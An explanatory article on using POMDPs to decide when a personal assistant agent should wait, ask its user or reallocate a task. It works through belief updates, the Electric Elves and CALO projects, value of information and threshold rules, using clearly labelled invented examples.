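# POMDP models of when a personal assistant agent should act, ask or wait

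## What must an assistant decide when it cannot see how its user is doing?

A partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, is a mathematical model for making a series of decisions when some of the relevant facts are hidden. Cassandra's *A Survey of POMDP Applications* traces some of its earliest uses to machine maintenance in the late 1960s and 1970s, where the hidden fact is the wear inside a running machine. By 2005 researchers were applying it to personal assistant agents, which are programs that track a person's meetings, tasks and deadlines and sometimes act for them. Such an assistant rarely has the information it most needs, such as how far the user has got with a task, whether the user is free, or what the user wants.

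A user is writing a report due on Friday. It is Monday, and the user has stopped editing the shared draft and sending messages about it. The assistant can wait another day, ask the user how the report is going, or reassign it to a colleague who has time to finish it.

Waiting, asking and reallocating the task can each be a mistake. If the user is stuck, waiting uses up days that the colleague could have spent on the task. If the user is deep in the work, a question breaks their concentration and may go unanswered anyway. Reallocating is the worst mistake if the user has a nearly finished version on their laptop, because the colleague then repeats the work and the user learns that the assistant took it away. The right choice depends on how the user is doing, which the assistant cannot see, and it will face the same choice tomorrow with one day fewer left.

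### From visible states to hidden ones

The problem is easier when the assistant can see everything. It can then be modeled as a Markov decision process (MDP), which has four parts. The set of states $S$ contains the situations the world can be in, and the set $A$ contains the actions the assistant can take. The transition function $T(s,a,s')$ gives the probability that taking action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. The reward function $R(s,a)$ measures how good or bad it is to take $a$ in $s$. "Markov" means that the probability of the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on how the world reached that state.

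For the report, $S$ could contain just two states, on track and stalled, and $A$ would contain the actions wait, ask and reallocate. In an MDP, the assistant learns which state holds before each action.

A POMDP keeps all four parts, but the assistant can no longer see the state directly. Instead, it receives observations from a set $\Omega$, and an observation function $O(s',a,o)$ gives the probability of receiving observation $o$ after taking action $a$ and arriving in $s'$. Varakantham (2007), in *Towards efficient planning for real world partially observable domains*, writes the POMDP as the tuple $\{S, A, T, O, \Omega, R\}$. Here an observation might be an edit to the draft, a reply, or a day with neither. A user who is on track also has quiet days, and a stalled one may still edit the title page, so no single observation is enough to tell them apart.

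Making office workers report their progress every hour might remove the assistant's uncertainty, but it has much the same problem as an idea Cassandra considers for lifts. Lift controllers do not know how many people are waiting or where they want to go. More buttons and sensors would help, at extra cost, but full knowledge would require every passenger to declare an exact destination, which Cassandra thinks is neither realistic nor friendly.

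### Updating a belief

With the state out of sight, the assistant carries a belief $b$, which gives a probability to each state. After it takes action $a$ and receives observation $o$, Bayes' rule turns $b$ into a new belief $b'$:

$$b'(s') = \frac{O(s',a,o)\,\sum_{s} T(s,a,s')\,b(s)}{\Pr(o \mid b,a)}$$

The sum in the numerator is the predicted probability of each state $s'$ before the assistant considers the new observation. Multiplying by $O$ weights that prediction by how likely the observation is in that state. The denominator is the numerator summed over all states $s'$, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities sum to one.

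The following example applies the formula to invented numbers. On Monday morning the assistant assigns a probability of 0.7 to the user being on track and 0.3 to the user being stalled, and it chooses to wait. Over a day, a user who is on track stays on track with probability 0.9, and a stalled user recovers with probability 0.2. The predicted probability that the user is on track after a day is therefore 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69. The day passes without an edit, which happens on 30% of days when the user is on track and 90% of days when the user is stalled.

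| | On track | Stalled |
|---|---|---|
| Belief on Monday morning | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Forecast after one day | 0.69 | 0.31 |
| Probability of a quiet day | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| Forecast × probability | 0.207 | 0.279 |
| New belief (divide by 0.486) | 0.43 | 0.57 |

One quiet day has nearly doubled the probability that the user is stalled. A second quiet day would raise it to about 0.75. If the user had edited the draft on Monday instead, the probability would have dropped to 0.06. The assistant does not need to keep a log of these observations, because the current belief contains everything in the history that is relevant to what comes next, as long as the numbers in $T$ and $O$ are right.

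The same formula applies to an unanswered question, since "no reply" is an observation like any other. Its effect on the belief depends on the probabilities in $O$, which someone has to measure or guess. If users ignore messages equally often whether they are on track or stalled, silence leaves the belief at the forecast. If stalled users tend to ignore messages more often, silence raises the probability that the user is stalled.

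### Why a policy over beliefs can include questions

A policy is a rule for choosing actions. It assigns an action to every state in an MDP and to every belief in a POMDP. If the number of decisions is fixed, the problem has a finite horizon, and the policy must also account for how many decisions remain. When the probability that the user is stalled is 0.57, for example, the best action may be to wait on Tuesday but to bring in a colleague on Thursday, when fewer decisions remain. From a given starting belief, one can draw such a policy as a tree, with an action at each node and a branch for each observation that might follow.

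The best expected return from belief $b$ with $n$ decisions left is

$$V_n(b) = \max_{a}\Big[\sum_{s} b(s)R(s,a) + \sum_{o}\Pr(o \mid b,a)\,V_{n-1}(b_{a,o})\Big]$$

where $b_{a,o}$ is the updated belief and $V_0$ is zero if nothing further is at stake after the last decision. (Varakantham's version also multiplies future returns by a discount factor, which a problem with a deadline can set to one.) Solvers store this function as a set of value vectors, each listing what one conditional plan is worth in every hidden state.

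The second sum captures the value of asking questions, because the assistant picks its next action after $o$ arrives and can pick a different one for each $o$. Asking doesn't change the report. But if the user replies "stuck", the assistant can bring in the colleague, and if the user replies "nearly done", it can leave the user alone. Without the question, it must use the same action in both cases. The model needs no special reward for curiosity, because the gain from asking comes from better decisions later.

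In an MDP, the agent knows the state and its policy already takes the right action in each one, so a question that only reveals the state interrupts the user without improving the agent's decision.

The standard teaching example is the tiger problem, and Varakantham gives a version with two agents. They face two doors, one hiding a hungry tiger and the other a reward, and each agent can open a door or listen. If both listen, the tiger stays where it is, and each hears it on the correct side with probability 0.85. An agent that starts from even odds and hears the tiger on the left should assign a probability of 0.85 to the tiger being behind the left door. A second report from the same side raises that to about 0.97. Listening is useful only because it improves this estimate. In Cassandra's maintenance problems, which have the same structure, inspection costs money because taking a machine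 apart uses staff time and stops production. A good maintenance policy may still include inspections.

### The Electric Elves

Office assistants had to deal with unresponsive users before their models included hidden states. In the second half of 2000, a research group at the University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute ran the Electric Elves, a team of agents that rescheduled meetings, found speakers for research talks and ordered lunch. Each user had a personal agent called Friday, after Robinson Crusoe's servant. Tambe, Bowring and colleagues (2008) report in *Electric Elves* that almost a dozen agents ran continually for seven months.

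*Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2002) describes how Friday chose between making a decision itself and passing it to a person, a problem the paper calls adjustable autonomy. The most common and hardest case was whether a user would get to a meeting on time. The user usually knew better than Friday did, but might not answer while everyone else sat waiting in the meeting room.

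The group's first attempt used decision trees, sets of branching rules that Friday learned from its user's earlier choices. One tree chose the action and another chose whether to consult the user. When the rules called for consulting the user, Friday asked and then waited indefinitely, wasting the other attendees' time. The group added a five-minute limit, after which Friday acted alone. Performance improved, but *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* lists several failures from round-the-clock use. One Friday agent cancelled the weekly research meeting because the time-out forced it to choose. Another volunteered Tambe for a presentation he did not want to give. A third postponed a single meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time.

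The MDP came next and fixed these faults. Its state recorded, among other things, who currently held the decision, whether a reply had come, the time relative to the meeting and the user's location, giving 2,800 states for each meeting. Friday could ask, wait, announce that the user would or would not attend, or delay the meeting to give the user more time to answer. The transition function included the probability of a reply in the next interval, so Friday's policy specified from the start what to do if no reply came.

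For a small meeting with the user in the office, Scerri and colleagues calculated that asking the user was better than deciding alone only if the agent could take the decision back when no answer came. The expected value was 41.9 for that strategy, 14.8 for deciding alone, and −277 for asking and then waiting as long as it took. These figures rest on the group's own estimates of costs and response times (five minutes on average for a dialog box on the user's workstation, an hour for a message to a handheld device). The agents' record in use also supports this, since they never repeated any of their earlier catastrophic mistakes after the switch to the MDP.

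By the argument above, questions have no value in an MDP, yet Friday asked them constantly. It did so because each question transferred the decision to the user. The user's reply settled the matter, and the model rewarded Friday according to the expected quality of the user's decision, which the designers had to specify. They also assumed that every reply was correct, so a user who asked for a 15-minute delay would arrive on time for the delayed meeting. The designers therefore set the value of asking by hand, whereas in a POMDP it is calculated from the model.

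### What the Elves took as visible

The MDP had no state for what the user intended. It used location as a stand-in, on the reasoning that someone away from the department shortly before a meeting will probably be late or absent. Scerri and colleagues acknowledged that Friday had "considerable uncertainty about the user's intentions and even location", but their MDP treated location as known.

Suppose two users are at their desks five minutes before a meeting, one reaching for a coat and the other starting an hour-long phone call. If everything else matches, they are in the same state, and Friday's policy prescribes the same action for both. A missing reply does little to distinguish them, because Friday registers that no reply has come but keeps no belief about the user's situation that it could update. The worked calculations also treat the chance of a reply as memoryless, so a user who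 has ignored a message for an hour is as likely to answer in the next minute as one who has just received it. The researchers found this a reasonable approximation for people who move around a building all day.

The simplification was tolerable for meetings, because location is decent evidence of attendance and within minutes of the start everyone knows who came. The assistant has much less evidence about a report, since no positioning device can track how much of it the user has written. *Demonstration of Teamwork in Uncertain Domains using Hybrid BDI-POMDP Systems* (Gupta, Varakantham and colleagues, 2007) explains that when a busy user ignores a request, the agent can no longer determine the user's progress with certainty. Its example of a harmful error is an agent that repeatedly reallocates a task although the work is going well enough.

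The invented numbers from earlier show how a fully observable model runs into this problem. An MDP policy needs a state before it can return an action, so after the quiet Monday a person or program has to choose one. The more likely state is stalled, with probability 0.57. An assistant that treats this as fact may reallocate the report at once, with a 0.43 chance of taking it from someone who was doing fine. It has no reason to ask first, because its model assumes the state is already known.

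Varakantham complains that research on such assistants had mostly relied on MDPs and ignored uncertainty in what the agent observes, either "potentially degrading agent performance significantly" or requiring unrealistic assumptions about what the agent can perceive. "Potentially" is fair, given how well the Elves' MDP coped with meetings. The criticism also applied to work by Varakantham's own thesis supervisor, Tambe, who co-wrote the Electric Elves article.

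### CALO

The new models were set in CALO, the Cognitive Agent that Learns and Organises, a software assistant for office work. According to AI Engineer's timeline of personal agents, the project dates from 2003 and was a five-year collaboration under the research institute SRI, within a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA. It covered managing tasks, scheduling commitments, preparing information and coordinating resources. SRI traces the research origins of Siri, the assistant Apple built into the iPhone in 2011, partly to CALO, according to the same timeline.

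One of CALO's key problems was a larger version of the late report case, with several users, interdependent tasks and a shared deadline. Varakantham calls it the task management problem. In *Exploiting Belief Bounds*, Varakantham, Maheswaran and Tambe (2005) had already argued that POMDPs suit assistants that monitor their users and must act periodically on what they find, though finding the best policy took a lot of computation. By 2007 Gupta and colleagues had a working demonstration in which each assistant used a POMDP policy to decide whether to do nothing, ask its user or reallocate the task. The policy's observations were progress estimates from SPARK, an agent framework under development at SRI.

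Varakantham notes that an assistant in this setting can't easily learn exactly how much progress a user has made or whether the colleagues who could take over are free. Even an assistant that is certain its user is stuck may therefore be guessing about where to send the work.

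## How is a task with a deadline written as a POMDP?

Varakantham and colleagues wrote the task management problem as a POMDP in 2005, and Varakantham's thesis works through a small version with a single task. Varakantham and Smith (2008), in *Linear Relaxation Techniques for Task Management in Uncertain Settings*, use the same name for a scheduling problem with no hidden state, where an overloaded user needs to know what tasks to drop or shorten.

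### Progress and time

A state in the small version is a pair $[x,t]$. The first number is the share of the task that the user has finished, which can be 0, 0.25, 0.50, 0.75 or 1.00. The second is the decision point, from 1 to 5, with the deadline after the last one. That makes 25 states. At each decision point the assistant waits, asks the user about progress or reallocates the task, and the clock then moves on by one whatever it chose:

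$$T([x,t],a,[\tilde{x},\tilde{t}]) = 0 \quad \text{if } \tilde{t} \neq t+1$$

The assistant can count the steps, so it always knows $t$. Only $x$ is hidden.

With time in the state, the designer can make the chance of progress different at each step. This is useful because, as Varakantham points out, some users do most of their work well before a deadline and others do it at the end. Suppose two users have each finished a quarter of a task at the third decision point, and nobody can gain more than one level per step. To finish, both must advance on all three remaining steps. A late starter who now advances with probability 0.9 per step has a 0.9³, or about 73%, chance of finishing. A user who did their best work early and now advances with probability 0.3 has a chance below 3%. An assistant that considered only current progress would treat them alike. The small model has no hidden state for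 the kind of user, so the designer has to know it beforehand and build it into the transition function.

Progress is also irregular from one step to the next. A user might complete two units of progress in one step, or none.

The thesis's small example leaves out whether colleagues are free to take over. In the full problem, the state also has to include this for each colleague, and "reallocate" becomes a separate action for each one. Adding one colleague who may be free or busy doubles the number of states to 50, and adding a second doubles it again to 100.

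### What the assistant observes

The observations are the same five levels of progress. In Varakantham's example, the assistant may read the true level or one level higher, except that it always reads a finished task as finished. Any error therefore overestimates the user's progress. A reading of 0 is always correct, but when the reading is 1.00, the user may still have a quarter of the task to do.

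Varakantham gives no probabilities for this example, so the following numbers are invented. A user starts from nothing. Over one step they make no progress with probability 0.4, gain one level with probability 0.4 and gain two with probability 0.2. The assistant reads the true level with probability 0.7 and one level too high with probability 0.3. After a single wait, these are the possible readings:

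| Reading | Probability of this reading | Belief about true progress |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.28 | 0 for certain |
| 0.25 | 0.40 | 0 (0.30) or 0.25 (0.70) |
| 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.25 (0.46) or 0.50 (0.54) |
| 0.75 | 0.06 | 0.50 for certain |

Asking a question can give the assistant more information, because a user who answers tells it exactly how far they have got with the task. But users answer only with a certain probability.

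All five observations in the example are progress levels, with none for "no reply", so an unanswered question would have to produce an ordinary noisy reading that the assistant could not tell from an answer. If users reply 60% of the time, a reading of 0.25 after a question would leave a 12% chance that the user had done nothing, compared with 30% after a wait. The chance would be zero if the assistant knew that the reading was a reply. A sixth observation for silence would fix this, and a real assistant would know whether the user had replied.

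### The sample policy

The thesis draws part of a policy for this example as a tree. The assistant first waits. If it then reads 0, it asks the user, and if it reads a higher value, it keeps waiting. After asking, it reallocates the task if it reads 0 again and waits again if it reads 0.25.

In ordinary terms, the user first gets a stretch of time without interruption. If the user makes no progress, the assistant asks a question but leaves the task with the user. (With the invented numbers above, four users in ten would make no progress in the first step.) If there is still no progress at the third decision point, the assistant gives the task to someone else while there is time left. A user who has made any progress keeps the task.

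Asking is useful even if the assistant can trust a reading of 0 and so already knows that the user has done nothing. In a POMDP the observation arrives after the action, when the state has already moved on, so the reply describes the user's progress at the third decision point rather than the second. If the assistant had waited instead and read 0.25, there would be a 30% chance that the user was still idle. An answer of 0.25 removes that doubt, so the assistant can leave the user alone.

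The tree also depends on how fast people can work. In a later chapter, Varakantham adds a limit of one level per step to show how many states it rules out. Under that limit, the reallocation in the tree would come too late to meet the deadline, because a task at level 0 at the third decision point needs four more steps and has at most three, whoever does it. The colleague can finish on time only by gaining two levels in a step, which the thesis's first description of the problem allows.

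### Costs and forbidden actions

The reward function has to put an interruption, a handover and a missed deadline on one scale. Varakantham mentions a penalty for disturbing the user but gives no figures. Only the relative sizes of the rewards matter, because multiplying them all by the same positive number doesn't change the best policy.

Users can also forbid certain actions in certain states, and the model records this as a reward of minus infinity. Suppose a user says that the assistant must never take away a task that is at least half done. The designer then sets

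$$R([x,t],\text{reallocate}) = -\infty \quad \text{for } x \geq 0.50$$

The assistant weights rewards by its belief, so the expected reward of reallocating is minus infinity if the belief gives any probability to a forbidden state, and so the ban covers more than the user asked for. In the table above, the assistant could still reallocate after reading 0 or 0.25, because a half-done task never produces those readings. It could not reallocate after reading 0.50, even though there is a 46% chance that the task is only a quarter done. If errors of every size were possible, however rare, the assistant could never rule out the forbidden states from readings alone, so it would never reallocate based on them.

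The assistant can lift the ban by asking the user about progress. If the user replies that the task is a quarter done, the belief no longer includes the states where reallocation is forbidden, and the assistant may reallocate again. Forbidding an action can therefore give the assistant a new reason to ask. A rule about time, such as "no reallocation before the third decision point", has no such side effects, because the assistant always knows which decision point it has reached.

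With a large finite penalty, by contrast, the assistant may still take the forbidden action. If the penalty for reallocating in a forbidden state is 1,000, a 0.1% chance of being in that state lowers the expected reward by 1, and the assistant will reallocate whenever the expected gain is larger. A user who thinks they have forbidden an action may therefore only have discouraged it. *Towards Efficient Computation of Quality Bounded Solutions in POMDPs* (Varakantham, Maheswaran and colleagues, 2007) describes the limit this way, as a penalty far below zero on certain pairs of state and action "to control agent autonomy". Both versions of the limit cause trouble for solvers whose error bounds depend on the lowest possible reward.

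### The hiring demonstration

The 2007 demonstration by Gupta and colleagues used policies of this kind in a running system. The scenario was a simplified hiring process with three users, Karen, Ray and Ken, who each had an assistant. Hiring an employee was divided into three tasks, and those into nine smaller ones. Progress on each smaller task was measured in steps of 20%. Any user could do any of the nine, but some were faster at some tasks. The transition function represented these differences in speed. For example, Ray might have a 0.5 probability of going from 0% to 20% on a certain task and a 0.5 probability of going straight to 100%.

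The system computed a separate POMDP policy for each small task when it assigned the task. This kept each model small. Each task has six levels of progress, so a single model of all nine tasks would have 6⁹ combinations of progress levels, or about ten million, before counting time. But the policy for one task doesn't account for questions about another, so a user with three tasks could get three questions at once, even if each was reasonable on its own.

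The program SPARK held the team plan and tracked each user's workload and progress. Machinetta, a program for coordinating teams of people and software agents, assigned the tasks and computed the policies. At intervals, SPARK sent Machinetta an estimate of a task's progress as a percentage. Gupta and colleagues call these estimates "beliefs", but each is a single figure, not a probability distribution. Machinetta then looked up the next action in the policy. If the action was to ask a question, Machinetta sent it to SPARK, which answered from its own records, updated with whatever the user had entered. If the action was to reallocate the task, Machinetta gave it to another team member, and SPARK updated its record of who was doing what.

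In the thesis's model, a reply reveals the exact state of the task, but in the demonstration a reply was only as accurate as SPARK's records. If Ray had finished half a task without telling the system, asking SPARK would not have revealed it.

In the demonstration, progress also never went down, and it stayed with the task during a handover. If Ray had reached 60% and the system gave the task to Ken, Ken started at 60%. The model therefore leaves out duplicated work, the worst mistake in the Friday report example. An assistant using a policy from such a model would probably reallocate tasks too readily in an office where handovers lose work.

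Gupta and colleagues report no measurements of whether the assistants helped users. They don't compare finishing times with and without the assistants, count interruptions or compare the assistants with a simpler rule. Their demonstration is evidence that the parts could run together.

### Changing the date instead of the person

In *Optimizing Task Completion Time Updates Using POMDPs* (March 2026), Eddy, Yel and colleagues also model late work, but the same person keeps doing it. They study when a manager should revise the finish date that everyone else is planning around. One of their examples is the James Webb Space Telescope, which NASA first planned to launch in 2007 but did not launch until 2021. An independent review found that the telescope's many small date changes had disrupted other people's plans and added to the delay and the cost.

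The state consists of the current week $t$, the date last announced and the true completion date $T_s$. Only the true completion date is hidden, so this is a mixed observability MDP, a POMDP in which part of the state is known. (The task management problem has the same form, since its clock is visible.) The manager's action is to announce a date, and repeating the last one amounts to waiting. The model has no action for asking a question, but a noisy estimate of the completion date arrives every week, for instance from a team meeting. The estimate follows a normal distribution centred on the true date, with a standard deviation of $(T_s - t)/3$. For a project that will take 22 weeks, that is about seven weeks at the start and two weeks by week 16.

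With $a$ as the announced date, the reward in each week before completion is

$$R = -8\,|a - T_s| - 2\,\mathbf{1}_c$$

where $\mathbf{1}_c$ is 1 if the manager changes the date to one that is still wrong, and 0 otherwise. A further penalty of 1,000 is meant to apply if the announced date is wrong when the project ends. (The formula as printed sets the reward to zero from that week on, which would cancel this penalty, but the accompanying text says that it should count.)

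Revising the date can also delay the work, because people have to replan. After the first announcement, each change of date has a 40% chance of adding one week to the project and a 10% chance of adding three, for an average delay of 0.7 weeks. The reward has no term for finishing late. A delay does harm by making the announced date wrong again and by adding weeks in which the date can be wrong.

Eddy and colleagues computed policies with two existing solvers, QMDP and SARSOP, for projects of up to 13, 26, 39 and 52 weeks. The largest version has 135,252 states. They compared these policies with two simple rules, announcing the latest estimate each week or updating a belief and announcing the most likely date. In 1,000 simulated projects for each policy and size, the POMDP policies earned a higher average reward than either rule and changed the date less often, reducing unnecessary updates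 by up to 75%.

One simulated software project would have taken 22 weeks if nobody had revised its date. It took 52 weeks under the latest-estimate rule and 36 under the most-likely-date rule. Both POMDP policies kept their early announcements for nearly the whole project.

The 52-week result follows largely from the assumed delays. A manager who changes the date every week pushes the finish back by an average of 0.7 weeks for each week worked. At that rate a 22-week project would take about 73 weeks, but the model caps it at 52. Eddy and colleagues chose illustrative parameters because they found no public dataset with regular estimates and true completion dates for many projects. Their figure for how much a revised date delays a project is therefore a guess.

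The comparison with the most-likely-date rule is more informative because that rule also maintains a belief, so it has a sensible estimate of when the project will finish. It still does worse because it announces each new estimate without accounting for the penalty for changing the date. The POMDP policies do better than this rule because they plan when to speak.

Keeping quiet is easier to justify in this model than in the task management problem. The estimates improve every week without penalty, and a manager who keeps a wrong date can correct it later, whereas an assistant that waits on a stalled user loses time it cannot recover. Reallocating a task is also harder to undo than announcing a date, because two people's work has already changed.

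The QMDP solver computes a policy as if the true state will become visible after the next action. This assumption did little harm here, where the estimates arrive whatever the manager announces, and QMDP earned about as much reward as SARSOP, which does not make it. In the task management problem, the same assumption would rule out asking, for much the same reason that a question that only reveals the state has no value in an MDP.

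## When is it better to ask or wait than to act?

Even in a model small enough to solve by hand, with two hidden states and two decision points, acting, asking and waiting are each best over some range of beliefs. This example uses the Friday report again, with invented numbers. The user is either on track and will finish, or stalled and will not, and this state does not change. The assistant believes with probability $p$ that the user is stalled.

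A finished report is worth 10 and a missed deadline 0. Reallocating the report to a colleague has a net value of 6 at the first decision point and 5 at the last, because the colleague has less time by then. Asking the user a question reduces the payoff by 0.5. The user answers with probability 0.8, always truthfully, and the answer arrives just before the last decision point. Stalled users are as likely to answer as other users, so the lack of an answer doesn't change $p$.

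### Solving the example backwards

At the last decision point, leaving the report with the user is worth $10(1-p)$ on average and reallocating it is worth 5. The two are equal at $p = 0.5$. Asking is worthless here, because the answer would come too late to change anything and the assistant would still pay 0.5. The best value with one decision left is therefore

$$V_1(p) = \max\{10(1-p),\ 5\}$$

At the first decision point, reallocating is worth 6 and waiting is worth $V_1(p)$, since nothing new arrives in the meantime. Asking is worth

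$$-0.5 + 0.8\,[10(1-p) + 5p] + 0.2\,V_1(p)$$

The term in square brackets covers the case where the user answers. The assistant then leaves the report with the user if they are on track, for a reward of 10, or takes it over if they are stalled, for a reward of 5. The last term covers the case where the user doesn't answer and the assistant has to decide using the belief it held before asking.

Up to $p = 0.5$, the value of asking simplifies to $9.5 - 6p$, which exceeds the value of waiting, $10 - 10p$, once $p$ passes 0.125. Above 0.5, the value of asking becomes $8.5 - 4p$, which falls to 6 at $p = 0.625$. So the assistant should wait below 0.125, ask between 0.125 and 0.625, and reallocate above that.

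| Belief in stalled | Wait | Ask | Reallocate | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9.0 | 8.9 | 6.0 | Wait |
| 0.2 | 8.0 | 8.3 | 6.0 | Ask |
| 0.4 | 6.0 | 7.1 | 6.0 | Ask |
| 0.6 | 5.0 | 6.1 | 6.0 | Ask |
| 0.8 | 5.0 | 5.3 | 6.0 | Reallocate |

If the assistant could not ask, it would switch from waiting to reallocating at $p = 0.4$. Asking therefore replaces waiting at some values of $p$ and reallocating at others. Asking instead of reallocating is a gamble. At $p = 0.55$, reallocating immediately yields 6 for certain. If the assistant asks, it has a 36% chance of hearing that the user is on track, which yields 9.5 after subtracting the penalty for asking. Otherwise it reallocates late and ends up with 4.5. The average is 6.3, slightly better than the certain 6.

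### Users who rarely answer

Let $\alpha$ be the probability that the user answers. For beliefs up to 0.5, asking is better than waiting when $p$ exceeds $0.1/\alpha$, so the less often a user answers, the higher $p$ must be to justify a question. The upper end of the range where asking is best also falls, because if the user doesn't answer, the assistant has missed the better time to reallocate.

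| Probability of an answer | Beliefs at which asking is best |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.10 to 0.70 |
| 0.8 | 0.125 to 0.625 |
| 0.6 | 0.17 to 0.50 |
| 0.3 | 0.33 to 0.41 |
| 0.25 or less | none |

When the probability of an answer falls to 0.25, the range of $p$ in which asking is best shrinks to the single point $p = 0.4$, where all three choices tie. Below 0.25, the assistant should never ask. It can therefore treat two users very differently even when it holds the same belief about both. At $p = 0.5$, it asks a user who answers 80% of the time, but a user who answers 20% of the time loses the report without being asked. At $p = 0.2$, the second user is better off because the assistant leaves them alone.

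The example also assumes a known, constant answer rate. When the user's availability is hidden and changes from hour to hour, the model's state has to include it.

### A free signal

Now suppose a signal arrives before the last decision point whatever the assistant does. It could be activity in the shared draft, and it points to the true state 80% of the time. At $p = 0.4$ the signal reads "stalled" with probability 0.44, which raises the belief to 0.73, and the assistant reallocates for 5. With probability 0.56 it reads "on track", which lowers the belief to 0.14, and the assistant leaves the report with the user for an average of 8.57. Waiting is now worth

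$$0.44 \times 5 + 0.56 \times 8.57 = 7.0$$

It was worth 6 before. Asking without the signal was worth 7.1, so a fairly reliable signal with no penalty helps the assistant nearly as much as a question that carries a penalty of 0.5 and may go unanswered.

If the assistant asks and hears nothing, it still gets the signal, which raises the value of asking to 7.3. Asking's lead over the next best choice, however, drops from 1.1 to 0.3. The range of beliefs at which asking is best hardly moves (it now runs from 0.125 to 0.66), but a much smaller penalty for asking is now enough to rule it out at every belief. That threshold is 0.8 with the signal and 1.6 without it.

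### What an answer is worth

The general name for these gains is the value of information. Laouar, Ho and Sunberg (2026), in *Leveraging the Value of Information in POMDP Planning*, trace the idea to Howard's information value theory of 1966 and define it for a POMDP as the difference between two values:

$$\text{VOI}_d(b) = V_d^{CL}(b) - V_d^{OL}(b)$$

Here $d$ is the number of steps left. The closed-loop value $V^{CL}$ is the value for an agent that updates its belief after every observation. The open-loop value $V^{OL}$ is the value for an agent that ignores observations and plans using only its forecast.

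This difference is never negative. Like $V_1$ above, the best value is a maximum over straight lines in the belief, so its graph bends upwards. By Jensen's inequality, the average value over the beliefs that might follow an observation is therefore at least the value of the average belief. At $p = 0.4$ in the example, a fully reliable answer would lead to a value of 10 with probability 0.6 and 5 with probability 0.4. The average is 8, compared with 6 for the unchanged belief.

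An actual question has a price, so its net value can be negative. Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Proactive Service Agents*, a survey of assistants that offer help unprompted, write the net value of a question $q$ as

$$\mathbb{E}_y\big[V_0(b^{q,y})\big] - V_0(b) - C_Q(q)$$

where $y$ is the answer, $b^{q,y}$ is the belief after hearing it, $C_Q$ is the cost of asking, and $V_0$ is the best value if the process moves on to the next decision without the question. For the report at $p = 0.4$, with no free signal, this comes to $7.6 - 6 - 0.5 = 1.1$. An answer that would change neither the belief nor the value of any later action can't have a positive net value, though Tang and colleagues point out that a question may still be worth asking out of politeness or to maintain a relationship.

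The formula compares asking only with moving on, so a positive result doesn't show that asking is the best choice. At $p = 0.8$, asking still has a net value of 0.3, but the assistant should reallocate at once because that beats moving on by 1.

Asking can be worth more when the assistant is less uncertain. In the report example, uncertainty peaks at $p = 0.5$, where asking beats the next best choice by 0.5, but the gain from asking peaks at $p = 0.4$, where it is 1.1. Some planners favour actions that reduce the entropy of the belief, a standard measure of how spread out it is, but Laouar and colleagues object that entropy alone does not capture what information is worth. They also note that two observations can produce very different beliefs that call for the same action. At the last decision point, for example, the assistant leaves the report alone at both 0.05 and 0.45, so it gains nothing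 by finding out which belief is right.

### Waiting as an option

Part of the value of waiting comes from the option to step in later. If the assistant could never step in, leaving the report with the user at $p = 0.4$ would be worth 6. With the free signal and a second chance to reallocate, waiting is worth 7.0, so the option adds 1.0. Without the signal, the option adds nothing at that belief, because the assistant would have learned nothing new by the last decision point and would leave the report with the user.

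The option to reallocate later can have value even if the assistant learns nothing while it waits. At $p = 0.8$, leaving the user alone permanently yields 2 on average, while waiting and then reallocating yields 5. Waiting is still a poor choice, because reallocating immediately yields 6.

Tang and colleagues build this option into a single number, the advantage of intervening over staying silent. Leaving out their cost budgets and their rules about permission, it is

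$$\Delta(b) = \max_{a \neq \text{silent}} Q^*(b,a) - Q^*(b,\text{silent})$$

$Q^*(b,a)$ is the expected return from taking action $a$ now and choosing as well as possible afterwards. Asking counts as an intervention. The assistant stays silent when $\Delta$ is zero or negative and otherwise takes the action with the highest value. For the original report, $\Delta$ is −0.1 at $p = 0.1$, 1.1 at $p = 0.4$ and 1.0 at $p = 0.8$. With the free signal, $\Delta$ at $p = 0.4$ drops to 0.3.

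A designer who scores silence as if the assistant could never help later will overestimate the benefit of intervening, and the assistant will interrupt too early. The error is largest when good evidence is about to arrive anyway.

### When a threshold on need is enough

Many assistants estimate the probability that the user needs help and step in when it passes a fixed threshold. Tang and colleagues prove that this rule is right in a one-step problem if the actions meet a certain condition. They note that earlier expected-utility rules for interfaces that share control with the user are examples of it.

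Let $N$ be 1 if the user needs help and 0 if not, and let $p$ be the probability that $N = 1$. Action $i$ has utility $u_{i0}$ if there is no need and $u_{i0} + d_i$ if there is, so its expected utility is a straight line:

$$U_i(p) = u_{i0} + p\,d_i$$

Suppose the designer lists the actions from least to most intrusive, and the slope $d_i$ never decreases along the list, meaning that need favours more intrusive actions at least as much as milder ones. Then, as $p$ rises, the best action either stays the same or becomes more intrusive.

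To prove it, take an action $j$ and any earlier action $i$. The gap between them is

$$U_j(p) - U_i(p) = (u_{j0} - u_{i0}) + p\,(d_j - d_i)$$

and it cannot shrink as $p$ grows, because $d_j \geq d_i$. Suppose $j$ is the choice at some $p$, with ties going to the earlier action. Then $j$ strictly beats every earlier action there, and since no gap shrinks, it goes on beating them at every higher $p$. No earlier action can come back. When the slopes differ, a switch from $i$ to $j$ can happen only where their lines cross, at

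$$p_{ij} = \frac{u_{i0} - u_{j0}}{d_j - d_i}$$

The last decision point of the report example fits this exactly. Waiting has $u = 10$ and $d = -10$, and reallocating has $u = 5$ and $d = 0$, so their lines cross at $5/10 = 0.5$. Asking has $u = 9.5$ and $d = -10$. Its line is parallel to the line for waiting and half a point lower, so asking is never best.

### Why a fixed threshold fails over several steps

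One step earlier, the line for the value of asking bends at $p = 0.5$, because it includes the value of the assistant's next action, and that action changes at 0.5. The actions happen to stay in the same order in this example, but the thresholds move. The assistant should reallocate above 0.625 at the first decision point and above 0.5 at the last. If a designer fixes the threshold at 0.625, an assistant that reaches the last decision point with $p = 0.6$ leaves the report with the user, for a value of 4, when reallocating it would give 5. If the designer fixes it at 0.5, the assistant reallocates too early whenever the first belief lies between 0.5 and 0.625.

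A threshold that depends on the time left would fix this, but it would still not account for what the assistant expects to learn. If the assistant cannot ask and $p = 0.5$ at the first decision point, reallocating is worth 6. Waiting is worth 5 when no signal is coming, so the assistant should reallocate, but 6.5 when the free signal is coming, so it should wait. The probability of need, the deadline and every cost are the same in both cases.

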